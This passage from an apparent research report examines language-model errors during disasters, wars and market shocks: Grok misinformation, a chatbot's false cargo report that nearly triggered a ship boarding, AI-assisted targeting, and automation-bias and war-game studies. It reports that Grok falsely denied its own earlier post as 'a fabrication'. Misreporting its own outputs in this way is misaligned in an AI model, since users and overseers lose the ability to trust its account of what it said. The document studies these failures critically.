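Flash floods killed at least 120 people in central Texas in July 2025. The next day, while rescuers were still searching for girls missing from a summer camp, users asked Grok who was to blame. Its answer began with "Yes" and pointed to President Trump's cuts to the weather service, linking them to poorer forecasts and inadequate warnings. Other users accused it of jumping to conclusions. A later Grok post said there was no evidence yet directly tying the cuts to the deaths, and dismissed a screenshot of the earlier answer as "a fabrication—I never posted it". The Los Angeles Times article *Misinformation is already a problem during natural disasters. AI chatbots aren’t helping*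 describes both posts.

The second post was more careful about the floods but wrong about Grok's own earlier post. It came after complaints, and the newspaper mentions no new finding about the warnings that would explain the added caution. The first post had blamed the deaths on the cuts. People could check that both had happened, but nobody had had time to investigate whether one caused the other. ChatGPT rejected the same explanation a few days later, citing PolitiFact and the Associated Press, but by then fact-checks were available. Grok did correctly reject a conspiracy theory that cloud seeding had caused the floods.

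A few weeks earlier, DFRLab, which investigates online disinformation, had studied Grok on a much larger scale. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) covers about 450,000 of Grok's posts from 12 to 15 June 2025. DFRLab used GPT-4.1 to pick out nearly 130,000 posts about the conflict. Almost half of those were about misinformation and verification, which supports the idea that people bring rumours to a chatbot during a war.

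The researchers looked closely at a few cases rather than checking all 130,000 posts for accuracy. One case was an AI-generated video of a ruined airport that had over 6.8 million views. Users tagged Grok under it 353 times and got 312 replies. Before X displayed a community note, a correction written by users, Grok described the video as showing damage at Tel Aviv's airport in 31% of its replies and at a different airport in another 3%. Grok sometimes contradicted itself within the same minute. Several replies cited text that did not appear in the video, such as "Beirut Airport".

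The model gave no stable answer across the 312 replies, but each person who asked usually saw only one, written as if the matter were clear. The duty officer also asks once and gets one page. If her colleague in the next county had asked about the same embankment, he might have got a different answer without either of them knowing.

Grok's replies improved after the community note appeared. It began citing the note within about a minute and did so 67 times, although some replies still treated the video as real. A quick correction can therefore help a great deal, but it didn't help the people who asked before someone had written it.

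Grok also treated an AI-generated video of collapsing buildings in Tel Aviv as authentic, citing genuine reports from CNN, CBS and *Newsweek*. The reports confirmed that there had been an attack, but not that the video showed it. Grok was more careful with a viral post claiming that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel. DFRLab read more than 170 of Grok's replies about the claim and found that they consistently described it as unverified.

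Similar mistakes occurred after the United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February 2026. X had its busiest days ever on 1 and 2 March, according to RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*. Critics say X encourages fake war footage by paying users according to the attention their posts attract. One widely shared video was said to show Iranian strikes on Israel but actually showed an earlier Israeli strike on Gaza. *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it*, by the Iranian fact-checking group Factnameh, reports that Grok identified the video as recent footage from Tehran. Grok's reply contradicted the rumour but was also wrong, so a chatbot's disagreement with a post doesn't prove that it has checked anything.

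Other chatbots besides Grok also made mistakes during this war. In February 2026, the British fact-checkers at Full Fact began to question Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models about claims just before publishing their own articles on those claims. They asked neutral questions that an ordinary reader might ask. The timing makes the test unusually relevant to live events, because the chatbots could not copy Full Fact's corrections. The chatbots made multiple errors, including wrongly attributing images and footage to Iran or Israel. But Full Fact chose claims that needed checking, so this test doesn't give an everyday error rate either.

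The public saw the mistakes described so far. Later sections deal with armed forces that used model output and with false headlines that moved markets.

### Emergency managers and their warnings

Hurricane Isaias made landfall on the Gulf Coast as a Category 3 storm. A county emergency manager in Alabama asked a chatbot to help him get people to take the local danger seriously. He then published a graphic showing where a "sting jet", a narrow band of very strong wind, might threaten the coast. The graphic was meteorologically inaccurate. Laura Myers, who directs the University of Alabama's Center for Advanced Public Safety, told Grist about the incident, which she had heard about from a meteorologist.

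Most emergency agencies don't allow staff to use generative AI, but Myers and most of the other experts Grist interviewed think its use is already widespread. Sarah Miller, who trains emergency managers, told Grist that people use free chatbots or their personal accounts. A ban may therefore hide chatbot use without stopping it, and an agency that doesn't know its staff use a chatbot can hardly teach them what to check in its answers.

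One argument for using language models to write warnings is that people write them badly under pressure. They use jargon, leave out things they assume everyone knows, and may not have sent an alert for years. A few weeks after a 2017 wildfire in California, a rainstorm threatened Montecito with mudslides. Santa Barbara County, working without AI, told residents of a "voluntary evacuation zone" to stay alert and be ready to leave. Most of them should have left at once, and the mudslide killed 23 people.

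Jeannette Sutton, who studies disaster warnings at the University at Albany, showed Grist how a model made by the company EM1 could rewrite a real flood alert from New Mexico within seconds. The original began "Breeched banks. The water is rising. EVACUATE NOW." and named a park that was open to people and pets. It did not identify the sender, the flooded area or the people who had to leave. The new version named San Juan County as the sender, told people to seek higher ground and warned them not to walk or drive through floodwater.

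The rewritten alert also had blanks for the flood's location, the evacuation area and the source of official updates. The model did not invent facts that the county hadn't supplied, which is a strength. But an official still had to fill in the blanks, and establishing those facts may take much longer than wording the alert.

The duty officer could use a model in the same way. If she already knows which streets to evacuate and which road is open, it can help her write a clear message, and she can check it against the facts she provided in a few seconds. The Alabama manager's chatbot supplied the weather claim itself, and checking that required a meteorologist. A clear alert could do more harm than an unclear one if it sent people down the wrong road.

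The evidence for these writing tools is still thin. EM1's executives claim that their model is already better than almost any human emergency manager, but the company ran the tests itself. Sutton isn't independent either, because EM1 trained the model on her research. About a hundred agencies and school districts have contracts with EM1, but none uses it to automate severe weather alerts. Rob Dale, who runs emergency management in Ingham County, Michigan, would let a chatbot draft an alert but wants to decide himself whether to send it. He has drafted practice alerts with AI but has never had to send one.

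Claims about speed have similar gaps. The US Department of Energy began using AI from the company Dataminr in January 2025 to gather information about incidents near its sites, including those of the agency responsible for nuclear weapons. FedScoop's *Energy Department offloads some emergency operations to AI* reports that the department's public inventory describes the tool as a way to speed up emergency reporting, but the article includes no figures for time saved or incidents missed. Sutton's example shows that a model can improve a message in seconds. To find out whether this helps in an emergency, researchers would have to time the whole job, including the checking, and count the errors in the alerts sent.

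### Does the wording of a request make a model less cautious?

The Alabama manager wanted people to pay attention, and the chatbot produced something that served that purpose. Okumura's experiments with business statistics suggest that the purpose of a request can affect a model's caution. Among the practical requests in the earlier figures, some asked for a concrete recommendation or for reasons to support one, and only 1 of the 200 answers to these was appropriately cautious about causes. Subtracting these from Okumura's totals shows that more than half of the answers to the other 40 practical requests were appropriately cautious. Asking a model what to do, or how to justify it, seems to reduce its caution more than a business setting does.

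Okumura did not test urgency, so these results don't show whether a prompt like "We have ten minutes" would make a model drop its caveats or become more careful. Researchers could easily test this by giving models the same evidence and question, with and without a stated deadline. They would also have to separate the effect of urgency from that of length, because hurried people often ask for short answers, and a model may leave out a warning to save space.

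Hurried questions can also contain mistakes, and there is better evidence about how models handle these. Suzgun and colleagues altered details in questions about real news events, as someone who misremembered a report might. Models that answered 88% to 96% of the unaltered questions correctly answered only 19% to 70% of the altered ones correctly. The worst model accepted the false detail 64% of the time. The altered questions were deliberately misleading, so the drop is weak evidence about ordinary use, but it shows how much a model's answer can depend on what the person already believes.

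The duty officer could easily make such a mistake. If she asked, "Which road should the buses take now that the embankment has gone?", she would be treating the two callers' report as settled. She could instead ask whether the embankment has gone, which would let the model mention the patrol that saw it standing. Even a model that correctly told her which road was open might leave her thinking that the embankment had failed. The model that detected the most false premises, at 80%, came only second in accuracy on the altered questions. The most accurate model detected just 59% but made up for it by finding the right facts.

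## What has happened when militaries and governments used model output in a crisis?

In the spring of 2026, during the United States' war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had produced with a chatbot. On the first day of that war, American missiles hit a school after military staff had used an AI-supported system to prepare targets. Most public information about how the two mistakes happened comes from anonymous officials, and only the ship case clearly involves an error by a language model. Experiments on security decisions provide some of the missing evidence, but in some of them the only players are models, so no person has to decide whether to follow a model's advice.

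### The Chinese ship

CNN reported the ship case on 18 September 2026 in Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four unnamed people familiar with it. Intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo, came from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered it into a chatbot. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, the chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals). It wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

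The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Only two of the four sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board, and by then military aircraft were in the air, according to Schuler's (2026) *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the intelligence and discovered that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They stopped the operation before anything happened on the water, and the ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

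Much about the mistake is still unknown. CNN could not determine whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, or what the ship was carrying. Without knowing the cargo, outsiders can't judge whether the chatbot invented the nuclear components or misread an ambiguous item, such as a pump with both civilian and military uses. Accounts also differ on who assembled the evidence. The Indian Express reports that the analyst gave the chatbot the signals intelligence, while Ynetnews describes the system as drawing on government databases. If the analyst chose the intercepts, they already had the material needed to check the chatbot's answer. Nobody has said publicly how long the analyst had, how much time passed before the aircraft took off, or what led someone to recheck the answer.

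The Pentagon did not reply to CNN. A defence official neither confirmed nor denied the story to The Daily Beast (*Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*), saying that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operational planning and remains committed to "the rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs".

One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", but that is a guess about how China would have responded. *U.S. Forces Raid Ship, Seize Cargo Headed to Iran from China* (Faucon and Seligman, 2025) describes a somewhat similar American raid a few months earlier. In November 2025, American special operations forces boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean and seized goods bound from China to Iran that had both civilian and military uses. That raid did not lead to a war with China, but boarding a Chinese ship during a war with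 Iran, and finding no nuclear components on it, would have been much more serious.

The earlier raid may also help explain why people believed the report. Officials who knew that Iran had been buying military goods from China would not have been surprised by a suspicious cargo. No source has said that they had the raid in mind, but expectations had earlier made a threat look real in the case of the *Vincennes*.

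Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, soon sent a letter calling on Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate the ship case and the school strike. Report's *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026) adds that they wanted access to cover any similar incidents that had not yet become public. The letter did not itself open an investigation. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* points out that the material the senators released did not independently establish that the failures had happened, since it cited press reports.

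The evidence doesn't show that a deadline caused the mistake. There was enough time to find the error before anyone boarded, though people were late to use it. Several intelligence officials told CNN that, more generally, AI has increased the pressure on analysts to produce and share intelligence quickly, and that younger analysts who are used to the tools may check them less. If so, using a model to meet one deadline can also make the next one shorter, because a manager who has seen a report finished in twenty minutes may wonder why another should take a day.

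### What the second use of AI changed

The chatbot first made the false claim in a chat window, where any reader would have known it came from a chatbot. The second use of AI put the claim into a document that commanders were used to trusting.

They had reasons to trust it. American intelligence standards require analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, and separate evidence from inference. A reader who sees the usual headings can reasonably assume that an analyst has done this. In the ship case, the format suggested that someone had examined the evidence for the cargo, but a chatbot had identified it. The first answer may even have contained a qualifier such as "possibly" or "consistent with", which the second step removed. This is speculation, since nobody has published either text, but such a qualifier would be easy to lose when turning notes into a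 formal report.

Formatting can also make gaps easier to see. The tool that rewrote the New Mexico flood alert left blanks for missing facts. An intelligence template could have a line for the evidence behind each important claim. A line that read "cargo identified by: chatbot, from manifest" would have shown the readers what to check.

An invented example shows how a shared format misleads even careful readers. Suppose that out of 100 reports, analysts have properly examined 90, of which 95% are right, and a chatbot has produced 10, of which 60% are right. Overall accuracy is

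0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%.

A commander who felt 91.5% sure of every report would be perfectly calibrated across all 100 but overconfident by more than 31 percentage points on the ten chatbot reports. If those ten were labeled, she could check them first. Otherwise, she would have to check all 100 or rely on luck, and she would have less reason to check any of them if the other 90 were more accurate.

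The ship case also differs from the laboratory experiments on time pressure, where participants knew that the advice came from a machine. The analyst relied on a chatbot, but the commanders relied on what looked like the work of their own intelligence staff and did not know that a machine was involved. Warning them about automation bias would have done little good unless someone had also told them which reports it applied to.

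The case doesn't show how often such mistakes happen. One of CNN's sources said that false AI output had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence community, but gave no number, and nobody has counted the accurate reports that models helped write. Analysts working without AI also make serious errors. Craig Jones of Newcastle University, who studies military lawyers, gave the flawed intelligence behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq as an example in Angelo (2026), *Trump’s strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars*.

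### Maven and Claude in the Iran war

The analyst used a chatbot to write a single report, but in the air campaign against Iran, American forces used AI to help prepare thousands of strikes. The main system was the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It also helps staff identify targets, match them with weapons and assess the damage after strikes.

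Maven grew out of a Pentagon project, begun in 2017, to pick out objects in drone footage, and most of it is not a language model. Anthropic's model Claude was added in late 2024. Shortly before the war, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to let the military use them for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Forces in the region used Claude in the first strikes anyway, according to the Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026).

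Published accounts disagree about what Claude did. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes it as an add-on that helps the other parts of the system work together and makes them simpler for staff to use, but doesn't recommend targets itself. By contrast, Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can use Maven and Claude together to list targets by type, rank them by importance, and produce new lists within minutes of a strike.

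If Claude mainly summarises what other parts of Maven have found, it might leave out a qualification, such as the age of a satellite image. If it also ranks targets, a mistake would change which ones a commander considers first. Nobody outside the military can say which account is closer to the truth, so it would be wrong to say that Claude chose the targets.

The speed of the campaign is better established. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a Washington Post figure that Air Force Times repeats. That averages about one every 86 seconds, though reviewers could have had longer for each target because many people worked at once and some targets had been on file for years. If a proper review of one target took two hours of staff time, reviewing 1,000 would take 2,000 hours, or 250 people working an eight-hour shift.

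Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said that AI helps leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that Maven lets commanders consult a single display instead of eight or nine systems. These advantages are real, because a commander switching between screens can miss something, and a target can move before anyone approves the strike. But both men had an interest in the system's success, and neither gave figures on how often the chosen targets were right to support the claim that decisions were smarter as well as faster.

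Pentagon policy requires a person to select every target. Critics doubt that the person adds much to the decision at such speed. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British research institute, warned that automation bias could make approval "a mere formality."

Amaral described a danger but did not measure it. The share of proposed targets that reviewers reject would be an ambiguous measure, because a low rejection rate could mean that reviewers approve everything or that the list is good. A better test would mix some known errors, such as a clinic on the no-strike list, into the proposals during an exercise and count how many the reviewers catch at different speeds. Records of how long reviewers spent on each target, and whether they opened the underlying images, would also help.

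### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, though counts vary. People soon blamed AI, but in March, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that sources blamed humans. Officials told *The New York Times* much the same.

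The basic error came from people and their records. The school stood on land that once belonged to a military compound. Satellite images showed walls separating it from the compound by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings in 2018. According to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, an American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main target database. Staff reviewed the building again in later years but did not update the target database, which still classed the site as military in 2026.

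A later Bloomberg investigation complicates the March account. It drew on more than two dozen current and former officials, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, some of whom described the Pentagon's own inquiry. The causes that inquiry found included outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who protect civilians, and an order for an overwhelming attack that left less time to finalise targets, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The inquiry also found that some staff had relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Maven had helped staff cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes, and nobody from the civilian-protection teams had reviewed the site, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

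Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The officials did not claim that Maven had malfunctioned. The company's reply is consistent with the finding about overreliance. If staff believed the system would warn them about stale data, but it was never meant to, they would have wrongly taken the lack of a warning as a sign that the data was current.

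This resembles the omission errors in Skitka's flight simulator, but her students had an aid designed to announce events, and they knew that it sometimes failed. Some of the staff preparing targets for Iran appear to have relied on their system for a warning it was not built to give.

It is harder to say whether more time would have saved the school. The error had gone uncorrected through several years of peace and at least one review, so careful people with no deadline had missed it too. But someone with an hour to examine the site in February 2026 could have checked a recent satellite image or seen that the school operated openly in the town. According to the Azerbaijani news agency Report, CNN reported that commanders had ignored a warning that the intelligence was badly out of date. If that is right, someone noticed the danger in time, and haste may have made it easier to proceed despite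 the warning.

No public evidence shows that Claude or any other language model helped select the school. The strike is therefore evidence about fast, AI-supported targeting and what people expect such systems to check. It isn't evidence of a language model's error, and the ship case is no reason to treat it as such. Calling the strike "human error" doesn't rule out a role for the technology. People left the database out of date, and a faster process gave others fewer chances to notice.

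The same case is also an argument for better AI. The analyst's 2019 note was in one system and the target was in another, a problem that software is good at solving. Palantir has since added tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies. That account doesn't show how many errors the tools miss, and people may be even more inclined to trust a target when a tool that usually flags problems doesn't flag any.

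### How people use a machine's advice on security decisions

We need experiments to learn how people usually treat such advice, because anonymous accounts of two disasters, one narrowly avoided, can't show that. The largest experiment on a military task is Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), which involved 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. After giving a first answer, they could see a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI system, depending on their group, and then change their answer.

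As Horowitz and Kahn expected, people's reliance on AI depended on how much they already knew about it. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among people who knew more. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject tend to overestimate how well they understand it.

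This finding partly supports the worry about analysts who are comfortable with chatbots but know little about how they fail. A short introduction to a new tool might even lead a suspicious person to trust it too much. But the experiment compared different people at one time, so it doesn't show that training has this effect on any individual.

In two other findings relevant to the ship case, people's answers depended on how hard the aircraft were to identify and on whether the description of the adviser made it sound highly competent. The description mattered for both human and AI advisers. A standard intelligence format may have a similar effect, by leading readers to assume that a claim comes from a competent adviser before they have considered the claim itself.

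There are good reasons not to apply the results directly to a command post. The participants were members of the public, and nobody would die if they misidentified an aircraft. The advice was a single answer rather than a page of analysis. Horowitz and Kahn's participants also gave their own answer before they saw the advice, which kept overreliance lower in the experiment with alien patients. Commanders who receive a finished report about a ship usually haven't already formed a view of its cargo.

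### How models behave in crisis games

Other researchers have tested how language models make the decisions themselves. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in *Human vs. Machine* (2024). In the published version, 214 experts played a war game in teams, responding to a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The researchers then had OpenAI models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, simulate teams of players in the same scenario.

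The models and the experts agreed considerably on the general direction of their responses but differed significantly on particular actions. The differences depended on which model the researchers used, how they instructed it, and whether it chose for the team directly or first simulated a discussion among the players. The simulated discussions were poor, with what the researchers called "farcical harmony" among the players. Describing all the players as pacifists, or as aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to what the simulated teams did.

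Given that last result, an official who asks a model for the opinions of a cautious diplomat and an aggressive general might receive two fluent statements that rest on much the same judgement. Newer models may play these roles better than the ones in this study, which are now old, but asking one model to answer in several voices is still not equivalent to consulting several advisers.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London used more recent models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in about 95% of the games, but full strategic nuclear attacks were rare. No model ever gave way or withdrew, although the rules allowed it. Losing models at most reduced the level of violence. Euronews (2026), apparently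 referring to the same study, reported that chatbots almost always chose to threaten nuclear use.

One of the models, GPT-5.2, was mostly restrained in games without a fixed end, but it escalated sharply when it was losing and knew that the crisis would end at a certain turn. This deadline differs from the one our duty officer faces because it changed the reward for waiting and left the model with as much computing time as before. If a game ends on turn 20 and the side with more territory wins, the last few turns are a chance to gain ground that the opponent can't take back. A human player might see the same opportunity. Even so, a hurried official who tells a model "we must settle this by midnight" may change what it recommends as well as how quickly she gets the answer.

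Twenty-one games between three models are too few to give reliable rates for any one model, and all the models had reason to treat the crisis as fiction. People also play aggressively in games, where they too have nothing to lose. Payne's study had no human players for comparison, so we can't conclude from the 95% figure that models are more warlike than people would be under the same rules.

The more important limit is that no official received the models' advice. A model that launches a missile in a game when it controls the arsenal may behave differently when someone asks it for three options with the risks of each. An official may also reject an aggressive option at once. But a model with moderate judgement can still do harm if people accept its false statement about a ship's cargo. The chatbot in the ship case made such a statement but, as far as anyone has reported, recommended nothing;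 people chose to prepare the boarding.

To connect the two kinds of evidence, researchers would have to give crisis teams the same facts but either aggressive or cautious advice from a model, vary the deadline, and compare the teams' decisions. If the teams given aggressive advice escalated more, and the gap widened under a short deadline, that would show that the models' tendencies carry over into human decisions. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people took advice, but not from a language model. Payne's experiment used language models with nobody taking their advice, and Lamparth and colleagues had experts and models play separately.

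### When speed is worth having

Some military decisions must be made too quickly for people to assess the situation unaided. Suppose an air-defence crew has about 90 seconds between detecting a missile and the moment it lands. If they compare the radar track with every scheduled flight by hand, they will not finish in time. Refusing machine help for the sake of caution would leave them undefended. A warning that reaches people in the target area even 20 seconds sooner may let some of them take cover.

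That is a strong argument for fast automation but a weaker one for a language model. The duty officer's page took a minute to produce, which would leave only 30 of the 90 seconds to read it. Radar software can classify a track much faster, and engineers can test it on thousands of recorded flights, though the Patriot incidents show that it can still make fatal errors. A language model is more likely to help in the hours before an attack, by finding a forgotten note about a site or summarising which civilian flights to expect. People have more time to check its work then, though they may not do so.

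The ship belonged to this slower kind of problem. A cargo ship takes days to cross an ocean, so someone who needed to know what it carried could have gone back to the manifest and the intercepts. The need for a quick answer about an incoming missile doesn't justify skipping that check. Officials obscure this difference when they describe all of these uses as "decision speed."

Faster analysis could also improve a decision if people spent the time they saved on doubtful points. A model might read 400 intercepts in a minute and leave an analyst an hour to examine the three that matter. Participants in the experiment on a town's contaminated water mostly did not use their spare time that way. A commander could require it, for example by setting aside time before an operation for someone to question the key claim.

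### When several agencies use the same model

Leaders in a crisis usually guard against a mistaken report by asking for another opinion. In *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, Keren Yarhi-Milo (2026), a scholar of crisis decision-making, warns that when all the opinions pass through AI, it may return leaders' own assumptions to them "with the authority of objective analysis". For example, a leader who suspects that a ship is carrying weapons parts asks about weapons parts, and the answer seems to confirm the suspicion.

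Head Topics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship*, which appears to summarise the same essay, describes a further danger, which the author calls "synthetic consensus". The CIA, the Pentagon's intelligence agency, the State Department and the armed services may all come to use the same models and overlapping data. Their assessments would then tend to agree, and a president could mistake this agreement for independent confirmation when it came largely from shared software. The author doesn't measure how often this happens, but the same mechanism causes correlated errors without AI when two agencies unknowingly rely on the same informant.

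In the ship case, a second agency might have asked its own model whether the vessel was carrying nuclear components. If that model could search recent intelligence reports, it would probably have found and cited the false one, which was in the standard format. The commander would then have received two reports that agreed because both relied on one chatbot's misreading of a manifest. Nobody has reported that this happened. It would have been most likely in the hours after the false report began to circulate, when people were looking for confirmation and had little other evidence.

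A summary can also hide useful disagreement. The essay recalls the night in 2011 when President Obama's advisers assessed whether Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan. They gave different estimates based on much the same intelligence. The author imagines an AI system combining their views into a probability of 63.7%. That figure looks precise but hides which evidence the doubters distrusted. Five advisers who all say 60% and five who range from 30% to 90% can both average 60%. The president would have reason to question the second group, because the adviser at 30% may know something that the adviser at 90% doesn't.

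Keeping a person in charge of the final decision doesn't solve this problem. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* argues that this is true of nuclear weapons, because AI in sensors and intelligence systems could give leaders false confidence in their picture of events. The president would still decide whether to launch, but might rely on a dozen summaries without knowing that a model had written them or that they were all based on the same satellite image.

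## How do investors and traders use language models when markets move?

Consulting the same model is a danger for investors as well as agencies, because thousands of investors may ask one chatbot about the same news. Markets are a good place to study this because exchanges record the time and price of every trade. When ChatGPT stopped working during trading hours in 2023, trading volume fell, which suggests that many investors had been using it. It is much harder to tell from trading records whether they had been relying on it too much.

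### Seconds, minutes and hours

People don't have time to think about a headline in the first seconds after it appears, but a program can classify it as good or bad news for a company and place an order, following rules that people wrote beforehand. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) reports that some trading firms use older AI techniques to refine their rule-based programs. At the time, trading models that act on their own did not yet appear to be in widespread use.

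Language models may also affect fast trading before it starts, by helping people write trading programs. *AIDA* (2026) compares 5,868 outage incidents at AI providers with activity on cryptocurrency networks, where programs profit from small price gaps and from other people's pending trades. During outages, people launched less new trading code, but the programs already running traded as usual. These traders seem to use AI to prepare their programs, which then trade without it. Cryptocurrency traders may not be typical of other traders.

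An analyst reading a company's results or a central bank statement usually has only minutes. Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market* gives an explanation from Cheng Qiang, an accounting professor at Singapore Management University, of how investors handle this. Financial statements can run to over a hundred pages, so an investor without AI picks out a few key items and starts trading, because competitors are doing the same. A model can go through the whole document quickly, and the investor still decides whether to buy.

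Retail investors, who invest their own money, often have hours to decide. Blankespoor, Croom and Grant (2024), in *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information*, surveyed 2,175 retail investors and found that nearly half already used generative AI, mainly to gather and interpret financial information. Unlike our duty officer, a retail investor who can't check a rumour about a bank can often choose not to act. That choice is harder for someone who owns the bank's shares and is watching the price fall.

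### A false headline and a brief rally

On the morning of 7 April 2025, investors were selling shares because they feared the effects of President Trump's tariffs. A Fox News interviewer asked Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, whether Trump would consider a 90-day pause. Hassett did not commit himself. Czopek (2025) explains in *Trump official didn't confirm a tariff pause* that accounts on X turned his answer into a claim that Trump was considering a pause for every country except China.

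WTTW's *How Actual ‘Fake News’ on X Caused Real Market Whiplash Monday Morning* (2025) reports that at about 10:12, prices surged and cheers broke out on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange. At 10:13, an X account called Walter Bloomberg copied the rumour and added a siren emoji. The account had over 850,000 followers and no connection to Bloomberg News, according to GBH (2025). Presenters on the business channel CNBC saw the surge and searched their screens for a headline that would explain it. By 10:15 they were reading the rumour on air.

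Reuters then published the claim, citing CNBC. The White House denied it and prices fell back. AP's *Bogus report on tariff pause briefly lifted markets* (2025) reports that the confusion lasted less than half an hour. Fortune (2025) reports that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose over 7% and then lost nearly all of that gain. Prices had already been recovering from a low earlier in the morning, so the rumour probably didn't cause the full 7% rise.

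The rise in prices helped spread the rumour. According to Poynter, CNBC told NBC News that it had been chasing the market's moves when "we aired unconfirmed information in a banner". By then an investor could see a surge in prices, a television banner and a Reuters headline that all pointed to a pause. All three probably came from the same distorted version of one interview, though they looked like separate pieces of evidence.

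AP says that the origin of the report was unclear but that someone appeared to have misinterpreted Hassett's remarks. People can do that without AI, so it would be wrong to count the headline as a language model's mistake. But if a trader had asked a model with search at 10:20 why shares had jumped, it would probably have found CNBC and Reuters and mentioned a possible pause, with links to both. Chatbots repeated the claim about a Chinese cargo plane in much the same circumstances. To check the claim about a pause, the trader would have needed to watch the interview or wait for the White House to respond, but prices had moved within a minute or so.

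Two days later Trump did announce a 90-day pause for most countries, though not for China. Someone who bought on the false headline and held might well have made money, and so not learned that they needed to check it.

### What happened when ChatGPT went down

If trading falls when ChatGPT goes down and recovers when it returns, people were probably using it to trade. A technical fault at OpenAI usually has nothing to do with share prices, so outages are better evidence than a comparison of days with heavy and light ChatGPT use. That comparison would show little about ChatGPT's effect on trading, because important news makes people both trade more and ask ChatGPT more questions.

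Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) used this approach in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* and found eight major outages during American trading hours between February and August 2023. The outages lasted from about 18 minutes to four hours, with an average of roughly two. The researchers also searched the news to make sure no other services had failed at the same times.

Trading volume fell significantly, by roughly 10% of the average according to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* and roughly 6% according to Lee. Both articles come from the researchers' own university, and neither explains the difference. Even 6% is a large drop for a product less than a year old. Chong compares the drop with earlier research on power cuts, which found that trading fell by 3% to 7% on the first full day of a cut affecting 0.5% of American electricity customers.

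The decline in trading became marked only about 30 minutes after an outage began. This delay fits people who use ChatGPT to read and think before they trade, because trading should have fallen at once if programs had been using it to place orders. The delay also means that the longer outages must account for most of the effect, since at least one outage ended within 30 minutes.

Trading volume fell more for companies that had released news just before or during the ChatGPT outage. It also fell more for companies owned largely by institutions that trade often. Cheng and colleagues therefore think ChatGPT increased professional investors' advantage over ordinary ones.

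WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes research that suggests the opposite. Retail investors' trades began to follow "AI sentiment", an AI system's positive or negative reading of company information, almost immediately after ChatGPT's release, and followed it less closely during outages. Short sellers, who profit when a share falls and are mostly professionals, had already been trading in line with AI sentiment for years. Both findings could be right if retail investors were using ChatGPT to catch up on what older tools could already do, while institutions found further uses for it.

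Eight outages is a small sample, even though the data cover thousands of companies. All the companies traded through the same few hours, so if two or three of those afternoons were quiet for some other reason, trading would have looked low across the market. Heavy demand for ChatGPT during big news might also have caused some of the outages, but that would probably have made trading look higher than usual, so it would not explain the fall.

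### Did ChatGPT make trading better informed?

Trades also had a smaller price impact during the outages, meaning that they moved prices less. Suppose that buying 10,000 shares of a company usually raises the price by five cents, partly because other traders suspect that the buyer knows something. If the same purchase raises the price by only four cents during an outage, one explanation is that fewer well-informed people are trading. Cheng and colleagues interpret their results this way. They also found that AI-assisted trading made share prices reflect companies' value better in the long run.

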